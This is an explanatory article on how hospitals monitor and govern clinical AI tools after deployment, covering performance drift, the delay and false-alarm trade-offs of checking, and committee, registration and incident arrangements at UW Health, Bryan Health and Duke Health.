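# How Hospitals Organise the Ongoing Oversight of Clinical AI

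## Why clinical AI needs oversight after it goes live

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning or a language model to inform, document or carry out patient care. It includes programs that warn nurses when a patient may be getting worse, programs that draft doctors' notes, and chat tools that answer patients' questions. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 American hospitals and found that 81% used AI in 2025.

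Before staff start to use an AI tool in real care (deployment), a hospital tests it or relies on someone else's tests. Those tests show how the tool performed on particular data at a particular time. Ongoing oversight means watching the tool after deployment, dealing with its failures and keeping track of which tools are in use. Hospitals and health systems (organisations that run hospitals and clinics under one management) divide this work in different ways. Some rely on a governance committee, a group from several disciplines that meets to approve and review tools. Others name individuals who monitor tools from day to day. In England statutory safety officers do part of the work, and accreditors and vendors do some of it from outside.

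### What the tools do

Risk alert software uses a patient's electronic health record to estimate the chance of an event such as a cardiac arrest or a return to hospital after discharge, and notifies staff when the score crosses a set limit. In the 2025 survey, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict risks or the course of illness among inpatients. Image tools mark suspicious findings on scans, and triage versions move urgent scans up the radiologist's queue. In the same survey, 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret images.

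Note-writing tools record the conversation between clinician and patient and turn it into a draft, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. This was the most common use, at 73%, and it drove the share of hospitals with any generative AI from 32% in 2024 to 77% a year later. Some 32% of hospitals were running patient-facing chatbots.

Mistakes are much easier to find in some of these tools than in others. A hospital can compare a risk score with what later happened to the patient, but only someone who remembers the conversation can notice that a sentence is missing from a note. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating note-writing tools, advises clinicians to write their own brief version of about one note in twenty before they look at the AI's version, because routine review misses omissions and gradual changes of style.

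The oversight a tool needs also depends on how much it may do on its own. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose five levels, from software that only supplies information to software that manages care and adapts as it goes. The important boundary is between a tool that prepares an order for a clinician to authorise and one that acts without anyone authorising that particular case. Beyond that boundary, a fault can reach the patient before a clinician has a chance to stop it. The scheme still needs independent testing, but it explains why oversight that suits an advisory tool may not be enough for one that acts.

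### How a tool that passed its tests fails later

A hypothetical hospital uses an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment improves the odds of survival. The alert combines vital signs with laboratory results, including lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of very sick patients. The hospital tests the tool on its own patients and data, a step called local validation, and finds that the alert fires for eight in ten patients with sepsis, which is a sensitivity of 80%.

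Some months later the laboratory installs a new analyser and gives the lactate test a new code. The alert software still searches for the old code, finds no result, and substitutes a typical value. It shows no error message and continues to produce scores and alerts, but it sends fewer alerts and its sensitivity has dropped to 60%.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model's behaviour can change even if nobody modifies it, because coding systems, devices and the data it receives from other systems change. *From Algorithm to Bedside* also lists coding practice and laboratory equipment among the causes of decline, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment in which older models behaved unpredictably.

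Drift is a change over time in a tool's accuracy or behaviour, whether it comes from changes in patients, data, practice or the software itself. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, sort the data-related causes into three types. Here, x is the model's input and y is the outcome it predicts.

- In covariate shift the mix of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and outcome, p(y|x), stays the same. An older patient population is an example, and so is a change in how the hospital collects data.
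- In label shift the outcome becomes more or less common, so p(y) changes, while patients with a given outcome look as they did before. Flu season does this every year.
- In concept drift p(y|x) itself changes: the same readings now imply a different risk, for instance because a new guideline has altered treatment.

The lactate fault is closest to covariate shift, which makes it easier for the hospital to detect. A sudden jump in the number of patients with no lactate value is visible in the inputs within a day or so. Concept drift is visible only after outcomes are recorded, and Dolin and colleagues stress that outcomes in medicine are often late, expensive to establish or never known. They add that an average can hide a decline confined to one group of patients.

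Even a decline that shows up can be easy to misread. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 earlier reviews of clinical AI after development. One of these, by Guo and colleagues (2021), found that researchers reported worsening calibration more often than worsening discrimination. Discrimination is the ability to rank sicker patients above healthier ones. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual rates, so that one in five patients given a 20% risk has the condition. A sepsis score can still rank patients as well as before after its calibration worsens, but because the alert fires at a fixed score, the alert will then fire too often or too rarely.

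Vendor updates can also cause problems. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) warn in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, a Duke University white paper based on discussions with health systems, developers and regulators, that frequent updates can alter a tool's risks. After an update, the hospital's local validation covers only the old version. Updating a model to correct drift also carries risks. El Arab and colleagues report a warning in the literature about retraining a model on data that its own use has already changed. For example, if the sepsis alert works well and doctors give antibiotics early, some patients never develop full sepsis. Their records show no sepsis, so a retrained model may learn that similar patients are at low risk.

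A tool can also fail while its accuracy stays the same. If a change of shift pattern sends the alert to a phone that nobody carries at night, a correct score is useless. People may also rely on a tool too heavily. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over conflicting evidence, and the reviews that El Arab and colleagues collected link it to workload, inexperience and opaque systems. Joyce and colleagues note a further difficulty with language models, which is that their output sounds authoritative even when it is uncertain. In the invented hospital, nurses may look less carefully for sepsis after a year of good alerts, in which case the fall to 60% would do more harm than it would have done in the first month.

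*The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, a commentary on note-writing tools, disputes the usual reassurance that having a clinician check the output is enough. Clinicians may have to answer for text they did not fully write, and to spot omissions that are hard to detect from the text alone.

Better testing before launch would help, but it would not remove the need for oversight afterwards. In a silent trial, the software runs on live data but staff do not see the results. El Arab and colleagues summarise a review of 75 such evaluations by Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), which found that performance often fell between tests on past records and silent use. Hospitals can detect that drop before launch, but no trial can detect problems that arise later, such as a laboratory code that changes after a year.

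Testing by others gives hospitals only limited protection. Hospitals had already widely adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool from the leading American supplier of health records systems, when independent researchers found that it had low sensitivity and could burden staff with alerts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears AI that counts as a medical device, but Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the cleared devices to a registered prospective trial. The agency has no authority over many note-writing and administrative tools.

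### Four questions for any arrangement

Hospitals already have a system for reporting patient safety events, which are acts, omissions or failures in care that harmed a patient or could have done so (near misses). The system depends on staff, patients and families noticing that something went wrong. Joyce and colleagues explain that this works badly for AI because patients mostly cannot see the tools, staff do not always know that AI is part of a process, and a report may not mention the software. In the sepsis example, a nurse might well report late treatment, but the report would not mention lactate codes, and the case would look much like any other late treatment. To find the fault, someone has to compare many cases or monitor the data going into the tool.

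The person answerable for a clinical AI tool inside the organisation must explain what happened if something goes wrong, decide whether to switch the tool off, and see that someone repairs it. This is different from legal liability, which means owing compensation or facing a penalty under the law. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) distinguishes more finely between legal liability, professional accountability, institutional governance and regulatory oversight. It uses "accountability vacuum" for responsibilities that no one has clearly assigned or carried out. The term does not mean that no law applies.

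Being answerable for a tool is often separate from being legally liable for it. A near miss normally leads to no claim for damages, but someone should still answer for it. A contract may make a vendor liable for defects while nobody at the hospital has the authority to turn off an alert on a Sunday. Liability also depends on the jurisdiction and the facts of an injury, and is usually settled long after the event, whereas a hospital can decide for itself, in advance, who is answerable. Joyce and colleagues want this decided for each tool and say that it often isn't. They describe two roles that many health systems use in some form: a clinical owner, who knows how the tool fits into care, and a technical owner, who knows how it works. A tool bought from a vendor still needs a technical owner on the hospital's own staff.

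Public debate tends to treat the two ideas as one. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, published a brief on who should bear responsibility when clinical AI fails (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The brief cannot make anyone legally liable, and a physicians' association has an obvious interest in sharing the burden, but the concern behind it seems real. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. Trust and accountability rested largely with institutions, and clinicians reported limited legal and organisational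 support when they met errors or uncertainty. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that making the institution responsible may do little to help the clinician at the bedside.

Some hospitals require staff to enter an AI tool in the organisation's AI inventory before it goes live. The inventory lists the organisation's AI tools, with the owner, version, purpose and status of each. Joyce and colleagues argue that compulsory registration makes unknown tools less likely to enter clinical practice. If the inventory also recorded each tool's inputs, the laboratory manager in the sepsis case could look up which tools depend on the lactate code before changing it.

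Each tool added to a hospital's portfolio, meaning all the AI tools in use at one time, brings another owner, another series of updates and another set of results to read. Richwine and colleagues gave hospitals a list of sixteen uses of AI, and hospitals with at least one of these uses had about nine on average. One use can involve several tools, so portfolios may contain more than nine tools. If a hospital reviewed forty tools every quarter, it would have 160 reviews a year, or more than thirteen at every monthly committee meeting. One proposed remedy is a governance operator, a named employee whose main job is to run oversight from day to day.

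### The arithmetic of delay

The figures below are invented to illustrate how much it matters whether a hospital checks a tool every quarter or every week.

Suppose that reviews take place T days apart and that a fault is equally likely to begin on any day between them. A fault that a review would catch then waits T/2 days on average. Two further delays may come on top: the lag L before outcomes are known, and the response time R between spotting the fault and fixing it or switching the tool off. If N patients a day pass through the tool, the average number exposed to the fault is

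N × (T/2 + L + R).

With 200 patients a day and R at zero, the results are:

| Time between checks | Patients exposed, L = 0 | Patients exposed, L = 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| 7 days | 700 | 6,700 |

Weekly checking cuts exposure by 92% when outcomes are known at once and by 55% when they take a month to arrive. It spares 8,300 patients in both cases, but the month's delay leaves another 6,000 exposed, whom more frequent checks cannot protect. A hospital whose outcomes arrive late may gain more from measures that don't need outcomes, such as the number of missing lactate values.

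Not every exposed patient is harmed. If ten of the 200 daily patients have sepsis, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% means two more patients a day without an alert, though doctors will recognise some of these cases unaided. With no lag, this adds an average of 90 missed alerts under quarterly review and seven under weekly checks.

Response time deserves as much attention as the interval between checks. If only a committee can suspend the tool, and the committee next meets in two weeks, the tool will be used on another 2,800 patients before then, however quickly someone notices a problem.

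The formula also overstates the benefit of weekly checks, because it assumes that the next check will find the fault. A week brings 70 sepsis cases and a quarter brings 900. A fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% stands out in either, but a fall to 75% is hard to see in a week's data. With 70 cases, chance alone commonly moves the measured sensitivity by about five percentage points, compared with little more than one point with 900. To detect a slow or slight decline, a weekly check has to pool several weeks of data, so it loses some of its speed advantage.

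### The arithmetic of false alarms

Frequent checking also takes staff time. Suppose a hospital has forty tools and checks five measures of each one every week, for a total of 200 checks. If nothing is wrong but each check has a 5% chance of signalling a problem, staff will receive an average of ten false alarms a week. Investigating them at two hours each takes 20 hours, or half of a full-time job. A 1% false-alarm rate would reduce the average to two false alarms a week.

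A stricter limit would reduce false alarms but make real faults harder to detect, particularly small ones. Dolin and colleagues recommend that hospitals use a formal statistical test and decide beforehand how large a fall in performance is worth acting on. Let M₀ be the tool's performance at launch, M₁ its performance now, and τ (tau) the largest fall the hospital will tolerate. The alarm sounds only when the data would be unlikely if M₀ − M₁ were τ or less. For the sepsis alert, τ might be five percentage points of sensitivity. Dolin and colleagues also point to methods that control false alarms across many monitors at once, which a fixed limit on each measure does not do.

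No formula can determine τ, though. Someone has to judge how many missed sepsis cases are too many, and someone has to be free to act when the alarm goes off. Hospitals can record those decisions in a monitoring plan, a written statement of what staff measure and what they do when a measurement crosses a limit.

### How common monitoring is

Nearly everyone who writes on the subject recommends monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks emphasised it. There is much less evidence that hospitals do it. El Arab and colleagues conclude from 25 reviews that practice lags behind recommendations, and that there is little agreement on what to measure, what level should trigger action or what the action should be.

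*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 sources and found only nine that described a monitoring method anyone had tested or used in a clinical setting. A third of the sources were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a companion review restricted to empirical work, found just 18 studies and reports, and the direct evidence from live use was weighted towards radiology. Both reviews cover published work, so they may miss monitoring that hospitals do but have no particular reason to publish.

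*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments, none of which described a formal mechanism for continuing oversight by clinicians. Yesil does not name the review, and concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent". That does not follow, because a study of how a team built and launched a tool may not mention what came later. The finding calls for even more caution than the previous claim and is best treated as unconfirmed.

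Hospitals' own reports are more positive. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government brief, used a national survey from 2024. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 79% said they evaluated or monitored models after launch, and 58% said they did so for all or most of them. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, by contrast, states that most deployed tools never receive a systematic re-evaluation. Both statements could be true, because the survey counts hospitals, not tools, and a hospital could answer yes after checking a model once, a month after launch. The survey figures are also self-reported, and about half the hospitals approached took part. Although the person answering was typically the chief information officer or someone in a similar position, 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital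 monitored its models. The questions covered only predictive AI, so the figures exclude the note-writing tools that spread quickly in the following year.

Chang and colleagues also report who was accountable for evaluating the models. Hospitals could name more than one party, and 74% did. The most common was a committee or task force for predictive AI (66%), followed by heads of departments or divisions (60%), a committee for clinical decision support (56%) and a designated senior executive (55%). IT staff came last at 41%. A quarter of the hospitals named four accountable parties. Having several evaluators may catch more faults, and the brief compares the pattern to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each check financial models. But in banking each group has a defined role. If four parties are accountable without defined roles, the sepsis alert could go on failing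 while each assumes another is checking it.

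## Review by committee at UW Health and Bryan Health

Hospitals most often make a committee accountable for evaluating predictive AI, but these committees can work very differently. At University of Wisconsin Health (UW Health), a central committee sets standards, and a small group for each tool keeps meeting after launch. At Bryan Health, a health system in Nebraska, a workgroup sorts proposals and gives the people installing a tool a summary of its risks.

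### UW Health's committee and subcommittees

*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how staff at UW Health formed a small workgroup for each of the first AI tools. The workgroup tested the tool on UW Health's patients, checked how it performed across demographic groups, and monitored its use after launch. An executive sponsor provided senior management's backing. After several launches, leaders needed an overview of all the tools and consistent rules for very different uses.

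UW Health then set up the Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee and turned the workgroups into its subcommittees. The committee's members come from clinical specialties, data science, informatics, IT, clinical operations, bioethics and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and software). They also include a law professor and staff from the diversity, equity and inclusion office. The committee reports to existing clinical and informatics leaders in the health system and the university.

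Anyone who wants to introduce a tool fills in the first part of an intake form. The committee evaluates the proposed use and can then commission a subcommittee with the right expertise to complete the form. The tool cannot be approved until the subcommittee has finished. Tools already in use when the committee began went through a shorter process.

The committee's guiding principles in 2022 were these:

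- Staff validate every predictive model, bought or built in-house, on UW Health's own live data, and clinicians review the results.
- Evaluation covers statistical measures such as sensitivity, and practical ones such as the alarm rate, fairness, cost-effectiveness and the effect on patients' health.
- A model's output follows the "five rights" of clinical decision support: the right information reaches the right person in the right format, through the right channel, at the right time. Where possible, the output leads to an intervention.
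- Monitoring covers statistics, operations and outcomes, and includes criteria for re-evaluating the model. Calibration needs particular attention because patients' absolute risk may change.
- Autonomy, beneficence, justice and non-maleficence, the basic principles of medical ethics, apply at every stage.

The committee covers tools for diagnosis and treatment as well as tools that help allocate resources, such as those that predict how long patients will stay. It excludes models with no clear connection to care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay. Research projects go to the university's ethics board instead. The committee may also leave out AI inside an FDA-approved device if UW Health cannot modify the model and its performance is well known. Liao and colleagues give the example of software that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The exclusion for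 devices is the hardest to defend, because a model that nobody can modify may still lose accuracy when a clinic buys a new camera.

After launch, each subcommittee meets to review its tool's performance, at intervals that suit the tool. Liao and colleagues don't give the intervals. By August 2022 the committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy, across nine applications. One of the retired models predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. As patient numbers grew, the hospital raised its daily staffing and no longer needed the prediction.

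Liao and colleagues regard such retirements, and the replacement of older models by better ones, as proof that monitoring works. They are good evidence that the subcommittees keep paying attention after launch, which many hospitals cannot demonstrate, but weaker evidence that a subcommittee would catch a fault. Liao and colleagues define retirement to exclude removals for errors or poor performance, and their tally lists no removals of that kind. Perhaps none of the nine applications failed badly enough to be removed, or perhaps one did and nobody noticed.

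### One tool's passage through the process

UW Health's opioid screener reads the notes in a patient's record and estimates the risk of opioid misuse. If the score is high enough, an alert recommending a consultation with addiction specialists appears when a clinician opens the chart. *Deployment of Real-time Natural Language Processing and Deep Learning Clinical Decision Support* (2023) records the approvals the screener needed. Committees for inpatient operations, decision support and nursing documentation had to approve it, as did a group of expert users of the record system. The AI committee then approved a form that set out the clinical problem, the workflow, the local validation and the plan for monitoring, including fairness.

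In a small local validation, two reviewers checked the screener against 100 past hospital encounters and found a sensitivity of 93% (95% confidence interval 66% to 99%). An interval this wide suggests that only about 14 of the 100 patients had misused opioids. Larger tests at two other institutions supported the tool, so approval was defensible, but UW Health still had much to learn from live use.

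Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2024) report in *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults* that over eight months in 2023 the software issued 4,328 alerts for 157 hospital stays, a median of ten per stay. Clinicians dismissed about nine in ten alerts without recording a reason, and the alert led directly to a consultation in 34 of the stays. Afshar and colleagues say that most of the reasons for dismissal were unrelated to the model's accuracy, but that is hard to know because clinicians recorded so few reasons.

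The overall results were more encouraging. The share of adult inpatients who saw an addiction specialist was no lower than before (1.51%, against 1.35%), and readmissions fell among those who did, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. Still, a subcommittee that looked only at sensitivity would have missed the many dismissed alerts, which is why UW Health's second principle, considering the alarm rate alongside the statistics, is useful.

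### What has changed at UW Health since 2022

Most of the tools in the 2022 account were predictive. In April 2023 UW Health began using a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, and it later tested AI note-writing. Frank Liao, first author on the 2022 paper and a senior director at UW Health, described this work to state legislators in August 2024. According to the minutes of the Wisconsin Legislative Council's *Study Committee on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Wisconsin* (2024), a multidisciplinary advisory council was overseeing AI and making sure that staff validated models locally. Liao also presented a different set of guiding principles: effectiveness, empathy, empowerment, equity and ethics. These are broader than the 2022 list and much less specific about what to measure. It is unclear from the minutes whether they replaced that list.

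UW Health's software cannot send message drafts automatically, and staff track how many clinicians send unchanged. *Responsible Use of AI to Support Patient Care*, Liao's slides for the hearing, puts the figure at 0.3%. A rise might be an early sign that clinicians had stopped reading the drafts closely, and UW Health could see it without waiting for patient outcomes. The measure is crude, though, because a draft counts as changed even if the clinician only adds a greeting.

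The other change is a named leader. UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *UW Health names Brian Patterson to new clinical AI leadership role* announced the first physician administrative director of clinical AI, effective June 2024. Patterson, an emergency physician and a co-author of the 2022 paper, oversees the use and evaluation of algorithms. The committee remains. According to IB Madison, Liao told a health care summit in Madison that a multidisciplinary group reviews "every AI solution before it gets put into practice". Taken literally, that is broader than the 2022 remit, which had exclusions, but a remark on a panel is weak evidence that the policy changed.

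### Bryan Health's workgroup and its sixty questions

Joyce and colleagues describe Bryan's arrangement as it stood in March 2026. A Data and AI Governance Workgroup first decides whether a proposed tool needs a full review. Its members are the leaders of five subgroups: clinical; information technology and security; legal and compliance; quality; and data analytics. Each subgroup has written its own 12-question assessment, so a review by all five covers 60 questions.

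The workgroup then combines the answers into a single risk profile and returns it to the team that will install the tool. The profile can cover problems with workflow, security, data, bias and ownership, and the team is supposed to deal with them before they cause trouble. For the invented sepsis alert, a good profile would have listed the software's dependence on the laboratory's code for lactate.

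Triage makes the process manageable. Sixty questions may be reasonable for a sepsis alert but excessive for a tool that tidies the layout of a letter. However, triage relies heavily on a first impression, and Joyce and colleagues don't give the workgroup's criteria. If the workgroup underestimates a tool, four of the five subgroups might never see it.

Joyce and colleagues say that Bryan staff were still defining criteria for overseeing tools after launch, including monitoring "for value and return on investment". Those are legitimate concerns, but a tool can save money while its accuracy declines. Until the criteria exist, nobody has a stated duty to check whether the risk profile's predictions were right, and the team may forget weaknesses it knew about at launch.

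### The case for committees

A committee brings together people who notice different problems. Josephson (2026), in *AI governance has to follow the work*, points out that technically sound software may create more work than staff can absorb or use data that the organisation has not authorised for that purpose, and that a clinician may recognise a problem that a software test would miss. Josephson draws on speakers from two technology companies, Surescripts and Oracle, but the point applies at least as well to hospitals. In the sepsis example, the laboratory manager knows that the code will change and the data scientist knows that the software fills in missing values, so they need to talk to each other to understand the whole problem.

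Committees can also provide some independence from the people who want the tool. Joyce and colleagues recommend that a governance team oversee the deployment team, with no overlap in membership if possible. This is difficult because the people who understand AI tools best are often the people who build them. At UW Health, Liao, Patterson and Majid Afshar wrote about both the committee and the opioid screener, and Patterson's research team built another of the hospital's models. Overlaps like these mean that a committee needs rules about when members should step aside, though they don't imply that anyone acted improperly. Liao and colleagues mention no such rules.

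A committee can also have the authority to refuse proposals. In July 2026 the American Hospital Association (AHA) published several health systems' accounts of their arrangements. AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* reports that the 25-member committee at CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. The committee also dropped the vendor of a note-writing tool that could not meet its requirements on patient data. An individual analyst would probably have struggled to end a contract of that size. It is impossible to tell whether 17 refusals make the committee strict without knowing how many proposals it approved.

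Lee Schwamm, who chairs the committee at Yale New Haven Health, told HealthLeaders that its recommendations go forward, are sent back for refinement or are refused. UW Health's one decision not to deploy a tool indicates that its process can also stop one. Joyce and colleagues say only that Bryan Health's workgroup returns a risk profile, so it is unclear whether the workgroup can block a tool or only warn the team.

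Finally, a committee can fit into a hospital's existing structures. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a non-profit organisation, gathered leaders from ten healthcare organisations to discuss AI oversight. IHI's *AI Governance* recommends that oversight become a routine part of the health system, with explicit thresholds for going ahead. UW Health treats AI launches much like new clinical guidelines and adapted its intake form from a template that staff already used for improvement projects. Bryan added its reviews to existing IT processes. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, has no separate AI committee and instead wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every board committee.

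These arguments are reasonable, but they are based more on how the committees are designed than on their results. Liao and colleagues report launches, retirements and faculty support. They do not compare how quickly UW Health found faults before and after it created the committee.

### The time between meetings

Hospitals have several ways to speed up oversight, since long gaps between committee meetings could leave patients exposed to a fault. Bryan Health triages tools so that some skip full review. Intermountain delegates decisions to cross-functional teams, which aim to approve or reject an idea within 30 days. UW Health lets each subcommittee set its own timetable, so a sepsis alert doesn't have to wait for the same meeting as a staffing forecast. The AHA advises committees to meet often enough to keep up with the technology.

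Most of these measures shorten the wait for approval, which may not be the main problem. The opioid screener's longest delay came from cybersecurity checks, which added six months. A committee can authorise someone in advance to suspend a tool that is already in use, and Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals plan how to pause a tool in an emergency. The accounts of UW Health and Bryan do not name anyone with the authority to suspend a tool.

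Critics of committees argue that no member has the job of watching a tool from day to day. Even a committee that meets weekly needs someone to look at the figures beforehand, so the best reply is to combine a committee with named individuals. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI tools in heart medicine, calls for both a named clinical owner and a multidisciplinary oversight body. Before anyone uses the tool, the body approves the measures, the review timetable and the changes that should trigger a reassessment. UW Health's director of clinical AI might fill part of the gap, but the announcement describes leadership and evaluation and does not assign anyone to daily monitoring.

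Liao and colleagues argue that their two tiers can grow with the number of tools, because the committee can create as many subcommittees as it needs. More subcommittees would spread the work but not reduce it. Afshar and colleagues estimate that staff support for the opioid screener cost $101,400 over its first eight months, or about $152,000 a year. Twenty tools with similar needs would cost roughly $3 million a year. Many bought products would need less support than a complex model built in-house, and the estimate covers technical support as well as monitoring. The subcommittees would also compete for the same data scientists and clinicians. At Bryan, triage limits the work before launch, but the work after launch depends on criteria that did not yet exist.

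### Tools that bypass intake

A committee can review only the tools it knows about. UW Health's committee is supposed to be the "front door" for clinical AI, reviewing tools before they are used, but Liao and colleagues do not describe a formal inventory of tools. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep an inventory but do not say whether Bryan Health has one.

Liao and colleagues are confident that the committee sees tools built at UW Health or the university, and any large deployment, because those need help from IT staff. It also sees products that vendors market as algorithms. They acknowledge that it may not see AI inside a broader product that the vendor sells as something else.

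That gap has probably widened since 2022. DHInsights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports on a July meeting in Los Angeles of about 50 people, including health system executives. Speakers described AI features switching on in software that hospitals had already bought, including finance and personnel systems and dozens of other products. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, argued that vendors will update these features on their own schedules and that no health system can monitor them all.

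Checks on purchasing solve part of the problem. At UCI Health in California, vendors must answer a long questionnaire about privacy, transparency and bias before a proposal reaches the committee, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, ‘yes,’ to AI at UCI Health?* This check cannot catch a feature added in an update two years later. To address that, Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals ask vendors to disclose updates, particularly when they add AI to an existing product. Someone at the hospital must then read the notices and decide which ones matter. Triage like Bryan's would suit this work well if it covers changes to existing products as well as proposals for new ones.

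Staff can also build tools themselves. Josephson quotes no hospital example, but reports that Casey Sansale, a product manager at Oracle, thinks AI could help someone build an application in a day. A nurse manager who made a useful discharge checklist that way would be unlikely to answer sixty questions about it, and might not think of it as AI that needs approval. Judy Molenaar, the chief information security officer at Surescripts, described a more practical approach, in which employers tell employees which models they may use, for what purposes and in which computing environments. A fast track could then handle low-risk experiments and send anything that affects patients to a fuller review.

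The hardest tools to find are those staff use without permission, often called shadow AI. Louis Jeansonne, chief medical information officer at Ochsner Health, told the AMA that dedicated committees can prevent it. The Los Angeles meeting gives some reason to doubt this. Most of those present had an AI tool approved by their employer, but almost all said they would be tempted to use a personal favourite at work if they could get away with it. A show of hands about temptation is weak evidence of actual use, and the attendees were unusually interested in technology, but they were also among the people who write the rules.

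Nasim Eftekhari, who leads AI at the cancer centre City of Hope, said that telling doctors to stop using unapproved AI tools works only if the approved tool is at least as good. City of Hope wants its own platform to bring 80 to 90% of one-off AI use back under its oversight. Even when a committee has the authority to refuse a tool, some clinicians who find it useful and have no substitute may keep using it without the committee's knowledge.

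### What the two accounts leave out about incidents

Liao and colleagues write that the health system is ultimately accountable for safe deployment. They do not say who is accountable for a particular tool when it fails, and they describe no procedure for incidents. The subcommittees' monitoring and the criteria for re-evaluation can be used to deal with a faulty tool once somebody has identified it. But they do not explain how a nurse's report of late treatment for sepsis, for example, would reach the subcommittee that understands the alert.

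Joyce and colleagues say nothing about incidents at Bryan either. Their description is a single paragraph, and Bryan's quality staff may well have a procedure that it omits. The sixty questions help identify who owns a tool's operation, but Joyce and colleagues do not say whether that owner must investigate a failure, or who decides to switch the tool off.

IHI advises hospitals to decide how staff should report harm and how to escalate problems. Under the framework for heart medicine, the oversight body would approve a reporting route before launch. A committee could do both without meeting more often. Duke Health has created such a route by adding an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports.

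## Compulsory registration and incident review at Duke Health

Duke Health, a university health system in North Carolina, has a committee for clinical AI, as UW Health does. It also requires every clinical algorithm to be registered and has a procedure for investigating incidents that involve one. Neither appears in the accounts of UW Health and Bryan Health.

The programme is called Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*, report that staff had been adding models to its portfolio since January 2021. An older membership list, Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*, shows subcommittees for regulation, for evaluation, and for implementation and monitoring. Each Duke subcommittee specialises in one kind of question, whereas each subcommittee at UW Health follows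 one tool. For example, a university lawyer and the head of the research ethics board help lead Duke's regulatory group, and a biostatistician helps lead evaluation.

Nicoleta Economou co-founded ABCDS Oversight, now directs Duke Health's wider AI governance programme, and co-wrote the white paper by Joyce and colleagues. Most public information about Duke's arrangement comes from people who run it.

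### Which algorithms must register

Duke requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* covers three kinds:

- Data-driven models use statistics or machine learning to relate inputs to outputs. The sepsis alert would be one.
- Clinical consensus models are formulas or sets of rules that experts have drawn from clinical judgement or the literature. The same inputs always give the same result.
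- Standard-of-care models follow clinical guidelines, medical societies' recommendations or published evidence.

The last two kinds need not involve AI. Duke AI Health does not explain why it includes them, but there is a good reason to. A simple score that adds points for a fast heart rate, low blood pressure and high lactate would fail in much the same way as the sepsis alert if the laboratory changed its code. The broad scope also means staff do not have to argue about what counts as AI, but a doctor who writes a short dosing rule may not realise it needs registering.

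Duke AI Health does not list the registration form's questions. Teams complete or update the form at each of the programme's checkpoints. They also document changes to a tool's inputs, interface, alert threshold or purpose that could affect how regulators treat it. Joyce and colleagues say many health systems' inventories cover the developer, data inputs, known risks and monitoring as well as basic details, and Duke's form may well do the same.

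### Four phases, one of them silent

Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, describe the four phases of ABCDS Oversight:

1. In model development, the team tests the tool on past records.
2. In silent evaluation, the tool runs on live data in a real clinical setting but sends no alerts to the clinical teams.
3. In effectiveness evaluation, a small group of users works with the tool, and the team compares its performance and uptake with an existing standard.
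4. In general deployment, the tool enters ordinary care on a larger scale, with regular monitoring for drift.

These phases have checkpoints. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* likens them to regulatory stop points, since a team must present evidence before it can continue. Tools that Duke buys also pass through checkpoints, starting at procurement, according to Duke Health's description of the programme.

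During silent evaluation of the sepsis alert, the software would score each patient as data arrived and store the scores where clinicians could not see them. The team would later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. This is a harder test than running the model on past records. An old record may contain a lactate result that reached the system two hours after the blood test. A model tested on that record can use the result as if it had been available immediately, but a live tool has to score the patient without it for those two hours.

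Silent evaluation also lets the hospital measure the tool before it influences care. After launch, early treatment makes some correct predictions look like false alarms, so the silent results are a good source for M₀, the tool's performance at launch.

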